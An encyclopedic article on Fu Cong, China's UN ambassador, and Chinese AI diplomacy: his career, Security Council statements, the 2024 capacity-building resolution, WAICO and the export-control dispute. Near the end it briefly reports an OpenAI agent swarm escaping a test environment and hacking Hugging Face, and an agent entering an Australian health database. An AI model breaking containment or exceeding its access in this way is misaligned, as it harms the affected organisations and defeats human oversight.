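# Fu Cong and China's positions on artificial intelligence at the United Nations

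## Fu Cong's career and the policy he speaks for

Fu Cong (born June 1965) is a Chinese diplomat who has served since April 2024 as China's Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the United Nations in New York. He spent much of his earlier career on arms control. In New York he has regularly presented China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The UN's 193 member states disagree over who should write the rules for AI and who should benefit from it. In 2024 Fu presented a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. He has since spoken about AI in the Security Council and in meetings of states that work with China on it.

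Xi Jinping, China's president, set out the policy in a statement of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, six months before Fu arrived in New York.

### Career

According to the United Nations' biographical note on his arrival, *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, Fu entered the diplomatic service in 1987, after university. Between 1997 and 2004 he rose from second secretary to deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control. He then spent a year in the foreign affairs office of the Xinjiang regional government, two years at China's mission in Geneva and six years as an adviser to the head of the World Health Organization. In 2013 he became the ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs.

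Fu's next two jobs are the most relevant to AI. From 2014 to 2018 he was deputy permanent representative in Geneva, working mainly on disarmament, and from 2018 to 2022 he ran the Department of Arms Control in Beijing. He became ambassador to the European Union in December 2022 and left Brussels in March 2024. He presented his credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres on 16 April, according to Minlu Zhang's China Daily report *New envoy reaffirms Beijing's support to UN* (2024).

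Published dates for the Geneva and Beijing posts conflict. According to some accounts, Fu stayed in Geneva until February 2019, but by then he had been running the department in Beijing for months. The UN's dates look more reliable. The UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of China presents credentials* says that Wang Qun, the previous head of the department, left it in 2018, and a later note from the UN Information Service (2023) places Li Song, the next disarmament ambassador, in Geneva from 2018. The February 2019 date matches an announcement of presidential decisions on ambassadors, so the formal order probably came after Fu had moved. The dates for the start of the Geneva posting differ less. Beijing Review's *China Calls for Safeguarding Post-War International Arms Control Regime* (2015) calls Fu the "newly appointed" disarmament ambassador in March 2015, a few months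 later than the UN's date of 2014. He may have received that title after he arrived.

Disarmament and cyber policy raise difficulties similar to those of AI policy, though none of these jobs had AI in its title. In all three fields, the same technology has civilian and military uses, and states tend to want tighter limits on their rivals than on themselves.

### How far the words are Fu's own

A Permanent Representative speaks on instructions from the home government. In most foreign services, the mission's diplomats draft a statement or adapt one from the capital, officials there clear anything sensitive, and the ambassador reads it out. Outsiders cannot tell how much Fu writes or changes himself. The Security Council's verbatim records list the speaker's name and language but not how the statement was drafted. They can be used to compare Fu with other Chinese officials who have addressed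 the Council on AI.

Zhang Jun, Fu's predecessor, spoke for China on 18 July 2023 at what Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Fu spoke on 19 December 2024 at a briefing chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among the main events of the US presidency of the Council that month. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke on 24 September 2025 in a debate chaired by President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea. Fu was in his second year as ambassador by then, but other states had sent presidents and ministers, and China also sent someone more senior.

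The comparison below is based on the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the Council's record of the December 2024 meeting, and a United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate.

| | Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Fu Cong, December 2024 | Ma Zhaoxu, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must be able to "press the pause button" | AI must be "under control" | AI must remain under human control |
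| Weapons | No "autonomous machine killing"; no pursuit of military hegemony through AI | Prudence by major powers; no arms race; humans control nuclear weapons | No lethal autonomous weapons that work without human intervention; prudence by major powers; no arms race |
| Technology barriers | Against "exclusive small clubs" and decoupling | Against "small cliques", decoupling and "small enclaves with high walls" | Against decoupling and "high fences around a small yard" |
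| Developing countries | Equal access and more say in decisions | Equal right to use new technology; more representation | Help with capacity; 200 Chinese programmes on AI and the digital economy |
| Role of the UN | "Central coordinating role" | "Main channel" | "Central role" |
| Task for the Security Council | Study AI in conflicts | None mentioned | Explore AI in peacekeeping; respond to misuse by terrorists and criminals |

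Most of the rows differ little across the columns. All three men asked for a "people-centred" approach and attacked unnamed countries that restrict access to technology. Ma's reference to a fence and yard adapts a phrase the Biden administration used for its export controls, which limit foreign sales of goods such as advanced AI chips. Zhang and Fu both called AI a double-edged sword. Even Fu's most quotable line, that AI is "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people", resembles a remark he had just attributed to Xi, who had told the Group of 20 that AI must not become a game for the rich and powerful.

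The differences mostly reflect the occasions. Fu devoted a paragraph to the recent meeting in Lima where the Chinese and American presidents had agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. Any Chinese ambassador speaking a month later, with Blinken chairing, would probably have raised it. The list of Chinese achievements also grew. Zhang could cite domestic rules, two position papers and an informal Council meeting that China had hosted in 2021. Fu added the Assembly resolution and a new Group of Friends, an informal group of states that promotes a shared cause, in this case AI capacity-building. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use, develop and govern AI. Ma added a proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation.

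Some changes are harder to explain by timing. Zhang told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using risky technology that might have serious negative consequences, but Fu and Ma made no such direct demand. Zhang compared AI to a wild horse that might run away from its owners, whereas Fu warned against letting fear "paralyse our progress". Fu was also the only one of the three who neither called for a stop to machines that kill autonomously nor proposed a role for the Security Council. These two omissions are not enough to show a change of policy, since Ma returned to both points nine months later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the omissions were Fu's choice, his ministry's, or an accident of a short speaking slot.

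Translation also limits what a reader can infer. Zhang and Fu both spoke in Chinese. AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an archived copy of a second English text of Zhang's speech, has a "stop button" where the UN's English version has a pause button. In the UN's version, Zhang accuses "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony. In the other, he accuses "a certain developed country", which could hardly mean anyone but the United States. Chinese nouns usually do not mark singular and plural, so a translator has to choose. Similarly, Ma wanted the UN to play a "central role" in the UN transcript of his speech and to serve as the "main channel" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The three different phrases in the table's row on the UN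 are therefore weak evidence of any change.

Fu's statements are therefore reliable evidence of the Chinese government's position on the day he spoke, but not evidence that he devised the position or privately believes it. The comparison also cannot show that he had no influence, because officials of one government will sound alike whoever does the writing. Fu was running the arms control department in 2021, when China submitted a position paper on military AI that he and Ma both later cited to the Council. He may have handled some of the policy he now reads out when he worked in Beijing.

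### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Fu told the Council in December 2024 that Xi's Initiative sets out China's position on AI development, security and governance. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), he said more briefly that all countries should discuss AI governance, promote it and share the benefits. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, described the Initiative's starting point as a technology that brings huge opportunities and risks that are hard to predict. Ma has also cited the Global Governance Initiative, a separate, broader proposal with a similar name that Xi made in 2025.

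Chinese officials have explained in speeches what the principles, including sovereignty, mean to them. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), Ma said at a UN meeting in September 2025 that AI governance should uphold "sovereign equality", the principle that every state has the same standing when states make rules together, whatever its size or wealth. Zhang had also applied sovereignty to domestic policy, telling the Council three months before the Initiative appeared that countries should be able to set up AI governance systems that fit "their own national conditions".

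Western governments are most likely to object to that second half. At the same 2023 meeting, the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". China could accept that sentence and still hold that no outsider may judge whether it complies. Fu and Ma both affirmed that AI should respect human dignity, so the disagreement is more about who checks whether it does.

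According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of his September 2025 speech, Ma tied sovereignty to a right of every country to develop AI, and wanted states to take part, decide and benefit on equal terms. For poor countries this is mainly a claim to assistance, because the right is of little use without electricity, chips and trained people. China can also use it to argue against American export controls. Fu called China "a major AI Power" in the same speech in which he defended the rights of developing countries. China may be sincere about the principle, but it also has an interest in it, both as an AI power and as a defender of those countries.

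Human control is the main safety principle. Fu asked for AI that is "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control", to be achieved through means such as risk assessment, testing, and a system that sorts AI into categories and manages each at its own level. Zhang had given more detail, calling for checks throughout the life cycle of an AI system and a warning and response mechanism for risks. Neither man said who would do the checking, or how much human involvement counts as control. The policy also includes broader commitments to "AI for good" and to peaceful use, under which AI should serve human well-being and nobody should use it to wage war or seek hegemony.

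Finally, China wants the UN at the centre of AI rule-making. Fu argued that rules made there would be more legitimate than rules made by a handful of countries, because the UN is the "most universal, representative and authoritative" organisation of governments. He also wanted "broad consensus" behind any norms. This is harder to reconcile with sovereignty than the speakers suggested. Enforceable UN rules on AI would limit every state's freedom to write its own, and the UN will seldom produce strict rules if it must wait for broad consensus. The two principles are easiest to reconcile when the UN only makes recommendations, as the General Assembly does on AI.

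### What the Assembly and the Council can do

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions on AI are non-binding, so a state can join in adopting one and then legally ignore it. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, an American one, on 21 March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Chinese-sponsored resolution of July 2024 was "urging" wealthy countries to narrow the gap with poorer ones. The resolution could not require them to do so. Both resolutions passed by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote, though some may have disliked parts of the text.

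Non-binding texts still have uses. Diplomats quote agreed wording for years, and the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for reports or create new bodies. In 2025 it created an independent Scientific Panel to assess AI and a Global Dialogue in which states discuss how to govern it.

The Security Council has fifteen members and, under the UN Charter, the main responsibility for international peace and security. Its decisions can bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2004, for instance, it obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on a dangerous use of AI is legally possible, but it would need nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Beijing and Washington can therefore each block any binding rule. The Council has taken more modest steps. At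 the December 2024 meeting, the Swiss representative recalled a presidential statement, an agreed text short of a resolution, in which the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

Some governments would prefer that the Security Council not take up AI. Brazil's representative argued in 2023 that AI is mostly a civilian technology, that treating it primarily as a security matter would be premature, and that the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, is better suited to a long discussion. Russia told the Council in December 2024 that it was not "the appropriate platform", and held that position in 2025.

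China has not joined this objection, although Russia says it helped draft the Chinese resolution in the Assembly. Zhang took credit for bringing technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time, and Ma called the Council's role "indispensable". But neither they nor Fu asked the Council to adopt binding rules on AI. China took its most detailed proposal, on capacity-building, to the Assembly, where no state has a veto and developing countries hold most of the votes.

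## The 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building and the bodies that followed

Fu presented China's draft to the General Assembly on 1 July 2024, less than three months after he arrived in New York. He did so on behalf of a core group of eighteen other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Zambia, and the Assembly adopted the text the same day. To pursue the same aims, China has since created the Group of Friends and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

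### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is five pages long. In most of its fifteen numbered paragraphs, the Assembly "encourages" or "calls upon" someone to act. Diplomats treat "calls upon" as firmer, but neither phrase creates a duty.

The Assembly encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans and to invest in it. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so" (a phrase that fits China well), to offer more training, technical help, joint research and AI centres. They should also transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse to share its model. Governments should weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI, act against algorithmic bias, and take account of many languages in training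 data.

The Assembly asks UN agencies to study the problem, report on progress and give countries suitable assistance, all within their existing "mandates and resources". It asks very little of companies, which it lists as interested parties alongside universities and the media. It encourages all these parties to cooperate and to remove barriers for groups such as women, disabled people and rural communities, but it does not ask companies to test, share or publish anything about their systems.

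The resolution addresses safety mainly in its preamble, which says AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" from design to decommissioning. It also warns, in hedged terms, that improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges". The preamble excludes military AI.

The resolution names no sum of money, creates no fund, sets no target for how many people to train and includes no way to check whether its recommendations are followed. On finance, it encourages the international community to give more. The only item with a date is a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face, due at the session that began in September 2025 and to be produced "within existing resources". The report was not meant to cover whether governments had acted on the resolution. The resolution never mentions computing power, although AI cannot run without it.

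Most of this is normal for an Assembly resolution. It does mean that the text by itself gave no country any AI capacity.

### The business-environment clause

In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI throughout its life cycle. The preamble lists sale and procurement as stages of that life cycle. A natural reading is that companies from any country should be able to buy, sell and compete in AI on similar terms.

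At a press conference within hours of the adoption, Fu used the clause to criticize American restrictions on technology and investment, which he said did not fit with an inclusive business environment.

The United States could have answered that the clause does not mention chips, export controls or investment. The clause covers only safe and trustworthy systems, without saying who decides which systems qualify. The resolution also leaves out military uses, which are Washington's main justification for its chip controls. An American company shut out of the Chinese market could also cite the clause against Beijing.

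Nearly the same phrase had already appeared in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, the American-led resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. There it sits in the middle of a long paragraph about the private sector, and the Assembly only "recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to bring such an environment about. The Chinese draft gave the phrase its own paragraph and a stronger verb. This was clever drafting, because the United States could hardly object to words it had proposed four months earlier.

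### Comparison with the American resolution

The two resolutions share a good deal more than that phrase. Both open with a resolve to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", and both deal only with civilian AI. The main differences are these:

| | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for developing countries | One paragraph with seven sub-points, including funding and "compute resources" | Most of the text; adds joint laboratories, training centres and national AI strategies, but not computing power |
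| Risks | Discrimination, damage to reliable information, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges"; bias |
| Safeguards | Testing before deployment, incident reporting, labels on AI-generated content, human review of automated decisions | Action against bias; attention to the risks of open-source AI |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
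| Privacy | Several clauses | No mention |
| Companies | Should obey the law and follow UN principles on business and human rights | Should join in cooperation |
| Business environment | "Recognizes the need" to collaborate on it | "Calls upon" the international community to provide it |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to consensus on safe AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
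| Report from the Secretary-General | None requested | One, on developing countries' difficulties |

Fu told reporters that the two texts were complementary, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He described the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building. That is fair, though "more general" slightly undersells the American text, which already covered capacity-building and was the only one of the two to mention computing power. The Chinese text has much less on safety, but its preamble reaffirms the March resolution, so the earlier non-binding safeguards still stand.

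The privacy row is harder to explain by the resolutions' different subjects. The Chinese text repeats much of the American definition of trustworthy AI nearly word for word but stops just before "privacy preserving". The drafters may have wanted a shorter sentence, or some of the countries they consulted may have disliked the phrase.

Fu's account and the text also differ on the UN's role. He said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but in the text the Assembly supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", a much older and less contested idea. Governing AI would include deciding what companies and governments may do with it, and China either did not ask for the resolution to support a central UN role in that or did not get it.

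### Negotiation and adoption

China held four rounds of consultations with member states and bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Fu said that China had "actively taken on board the reasonable views" of other members, a remark that does not show which views, if any, it rejected.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, also wrote of "over 140 countries saying yes". More than 140 of the 193 members co-sponsored the resolution, but the Assembly adopted it by consensus, without a vote. Co-sponsorship is a better measure of support than consensus, because a government has to put its name to the text. The American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China.

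The China Daily reporter Minlu Zhang (2024) wrote in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* that the United States was a late co-sponsor of the Chinese resolution. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process and said he looked forward to more cooperation. Neither news report quotes an American official on the Chinese text, so the co-sponsorship is the best evidence of Washington's view of it. It shows that the United States was willing to accept the wording, but not that it accepted Fu's reading of paragraph 6, which he gave to reporters only after the adoption.

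Many countries supported both the American and Chinese resolutions. Brazil, Sierra Leone, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia were all early sponsors of the American draft in March and members of China's core group in July.

### The Action Plan and the Group of Friends

In September 2024 China launched its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. China and Zambia also hosted a high-level meeting to help member states understand AI and share its benefits, as UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* records. Fu later presented the plan and the Group of Friends together as steps to carry out the resolution. Other countries had negotiated the resolution but not the plan, which is a Chinese government programme.

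China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends. Official accounts are vague about its age. In May 2026, Fu spoke of "the past two years since its establishment" in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), while Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports him saying more than two years. Neither can be exactly right, because Fu had said a year earlier that the Group came after the resolution. He mentioned it to the Security Council on 19 December 2024, so China and Zambia must have founded it between the resolution's adoption and that date.

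The Group's activities are meetings and courses. In April 2025 its co-chairs sent UN members and international organisations a questionnaire asking what they wanted from it. By May 2026, Fu said, the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. He announced another workshop in Zhejiang province at the end of that month for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs was to co-host it, which gives the Group a link to the UN's own development work. The New York meeting where Fu spoke drew more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University.

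The workshop figures look odd beside earlier ones. In May 2025 Fu had reported two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. If both speeches counted the same kinds of people, the third workshop added fewer than twenty. It is more likely that they counted different groups, because "participants" could include Chinese experts and staff of international organisations, while "representatives from member states" would not.

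Either way, these numbers measure attendance. Fu did not report any later results that would show countries had gained capacity, such as a ministry writing an AI strategy it could not have written before, a university starting a course, or a hospital getting a system working. He said the participants had been able to "witness firsthand the dynamic momentum of AI development", which sounds as much like a tour of Chinese industry as a course. A tour can help officials decide what to buy, and can also help Chinese companies sell to them.

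Two hundred people is also very few. Spread over 40 countries, it comes to five each.

### WAICO

China's next project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was much bigger. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Secretary-General Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

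Unlike the Group of Friends, WAICO is based on a treaty. A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

Fu explained WAICO to representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations at a briefing in New York on 31 July 2026, as China Daily (2026) reported. He called it "China's concrete response to the aspirations of the Global South" and said that any country could join. He listed its work as capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. He said that it would complement and reinforce the UN's work, and that the UN would remain "the main channel and the main platform" for governing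 AI.

Fu also answered a question about regulation, saying that too much of it would "stifle innovation" but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to the dangers of AI. Almost any government, including the American one, would agree with that. Governments disagree about how much regulation is too much, and the report of his answer contains nothing on that.

Moses Jeres, a counsellor at the UN mission of Zambia, a country friendly to China, said at the briefing that computing power is the main constraint for most African countries. In his view, they have ambition and talent but lack computing infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. He welcomed the promises China had made in Shanghai on access to computing. But if he is right, the workshops have mostly supplied training when the main constraint was computing power, because an engineer who takes a course in Shanghai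 can do little with what she learned if her country has no data centre.

China's other offer is open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They spare users the cost of training a model, but users still need machines to run it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model just before the Shanghai conference. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs a cluster of expensive chips to run. Smaller models need far less hardware, and users can also rent access to a large one cheaply, though they then depend on whoever runs it. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said at the briefing that developing countries need the data, computing capacity and tools to build and adapt AI for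 themselves, as well as finished products.

The best-documented Chinese pledge is again training. Xi promised 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is far more than the Group of Friends' 200 people, but still only 1,000 a year for all developing countries. It is unclear how much of this training WAICO will run, since Chatham House describes the places as coming through cooperation centres with groupings such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

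### A complement to the UN or a rival

Analysts have been sceptical of Fu's claim that WAICO complements the UN. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* likewise describes an ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. WAICO is legally outside the UN system, since its founding agreement makes it an independent organisation. But many independent organisations work well with the UN, so this alone does not refute Fu's claim.

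In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued that WAICO can matter without replacing any UN body. Caster argued that it can train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards until Chinese approaches look like normal practice, and that its members can then promote those approaches in more influential forums. Caster's main worry is that they put state control of information ahead of human rights.

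Fu's list of WAICO's functions, as reported, left out standards, which are the part to watch. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" first. If WAICO passes its work on to the UN's existing standards bodies, Fu's description will remain largely accurate. If it issues its own standards, it would compete with the UN, and members that rely on Chinese models and equipment would have good reason to adopt them.

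Veronika Blablová, also writing for CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a "container" for things China already does with individual countries, and thinks it is a mistake to start from rule-making. Its value to Beijing may lie in more partners, more openings for Chinese AI, and a bloc of states ready to back China's positions at the UN. A bloc of 38 states would be about a fifth of the General Assembly. Her reading is the most convincing of the sceptical ones, because it fits what China has offered so far and would also explain why Fu speaks so warmly of the UN.

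Chinese officials reply that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that membership is open to all. One of WAICO's three stated priorities is to help the UN play a better role, according to SESEC. At Fu's briefing, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity-building a priority, but said that initiatives should complement one another and that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

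The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution in 2024 but later became much less accommodating. By August 2026 the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, warning them against "duplicative initiatives", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it when the article appeared.

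Countries have so far been reluctant to choose sides. Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Serbia, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Zambia all sponsored the American resolution in early 2024, and all had signed up to WAICO by early August 2026. But seven of the eighteen countries in the core group behind China's own resolution were not on WAICO's member list at that point, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which have more money for computing power than most. India has also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

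Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. A ninth had followed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the same figure on 9 November, so membership seems to have stopped growing, unless the ministry's count of "founding" members excluded countries that joined later.

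A signature does not usually bind a country until it ratifies the agreement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, according to a dispatch by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He promised a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The dispatch does not include a budget or opening date.

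## Security Council speeches on technology barriers, AI risk and UN authority

At the press conference that followed the July 2024 resolution, Fu criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He called the rule "sanctions" and asked Washington to lift them, ABC News reported, although the rule was not yet in force. He also said that it would divide the world into different standards and rules for AI. He has since expanded that claim in the Security Council into a general case against American technology controls.

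### The argument against export controls

The fullest version came on 21 October 2024, at a Council briefing on science and international security, where Fu argued roughly as follows:

1. Modern science advanced through exchange between countries, and countries can manage its risks only by cooperating.
2. Some countries stretch the idea of national security to justify restrictions that have little to do with it. They really want to keep a monopoly on technology and hold others back.
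3. These restrictions disrupt supply chains, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and push the world towards two markets with two sets of rules.
4. Developing countries that miss out on technology become weak links in everyone's security.

Fu concluded that these "man-made divisions" would do more harm to international peace and security than the risks of the technology itself. He wanted governments to drop the barriers and use the UN as the main platform for governing technology.

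Without naming the United States, Fu attacked the "small yard and high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and open trade in the rest. He said it had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain". In December, at a meeting chaired by Blinken, he added that decoupling goes against the laws of the market economy, according to the UN Security Council record. This argument is awkward for China because its government heavily subsidises the chip industry.

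Fu's argument depends mostly on the premise that the controls do not protect security. If they do, they might be worth the damage to supply chains. Fu called the security reasons "far-fetched" but did not examine any particular control. He also did not estimate how dangerous the technology is, which he would need to do to say that divisions are worse. He cited Secretary-General Guterres's warning about a divided world, but Guterres has given that warning since 2019 and has aimed it at both of the largest economies.

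The fourth premise is better because it holds whatever Washington's motives are. A power company with poor cyber defences endangers its neighbours as well as itself. That is a reason to help Zambia protect its networks, but it does little to show that China, a major AI power, should be able to buy the best American chips.

### The 2021 resolution on peaceful uses

China was making Fu's argument before the dispute over AI chips. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. The Assembly urged states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States and most European countries voted against. They saw the text as an attack on the groups in which supplier countries coordinate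 export controls, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use goods and does not include China.

Fu was head of arms control in Beijing at the time, so he almost certainly oversaw the draft. In October 2024 he told the Council that China would "continue to champion" the resolution.

When China asked the Assembly fairly directly to criticise export restrictions, fewer than half of the UN's members voted yes. Its 2024 text on AI capacity had more than 140 co-sponsors, so Chinese diplomats had a good reason to talk about development.

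The 2021 text also shows that Fu accepts some controls. He told the Council that developing countries should have peaceful technology without discrimination "while advancing non-proliferation goals". This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. But under that treaty, inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Nobody inspects data centres in this way, so a seller has to trust the buyer or refuse the sale. Fu has not proposed such inspections.

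### The American case and China's own restrictions

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the rule by arguing that the same chips can train a chatbot, simulate a nuclear explosion, help to break codes or run mass surveillance. Once a chip is in China, the US government can't easily find out who is using it. China also has an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, so chips sold to a civilian company may end up with the military.

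This is a serious argument, and Fu does not answer it in his speeches. His complaint about how much technology the US restricts is stronger. The US widened its chip rules in 2023 and again on 2 December 2024, when it also added 140 companies to its restricted list. A year later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. It is hard to see how taking a share of the revenue would reduce any danger the chip poses in Chinese hands.

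Russia's representative also criticised American restrictions at the December 2024 meeting. He complained that Washington had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier, citing as an example NtechLab, a facial recognition company. The example was poorly chosen, because Blinken had just told the Council that repressive regimes use AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents.

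Fu's principles also count against China's own conduct:

- In August 2020 China added several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, to its list of restricted exports.
- In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. On 3 December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States altogether.
- In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended this rule and the metals ban the following month, for about a year, as part of a trade truce.

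The 2024 ban is the hardest to reconcile with Fu's speeches. It applied to one country, and China justified it on national security grounds. Sixteen days later, Fu told the Council that China "firmly opposes" discriminatory barriers and decoupling.

China defends the ban as retaliation, and the timing supports this, since the ban came a day after the new American controls. But by retaliating in this way, China accepted that national security can justify cutting a rival off from technology, which makes it much harder for Fu to argue that such controls are wrong in principle. He can still argue that the American controls are too broad or that Washington started it.

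### The meeting on frontier AI, September 2026

France called the Council meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

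Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists four briefers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify each other's compliance. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents do, and argued for more open-source AI.

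No Chinese company was on the list, although DeepSeek and Moonshot had been expected, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

Fu's speech treated technology barriers differently from 2024, when he had mostly complained that some countries would not sell. This time, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary, he said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and he criticised those who force others to take sides. Jiemian News headlined its report *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* ("China stresses that AI development should not be politicised", 2026). The State Department had drafted its warning letter to partners a month earlier. By then China had AI to export and an organisation to promote, so Fu was defending its customers as well as its suppliers.

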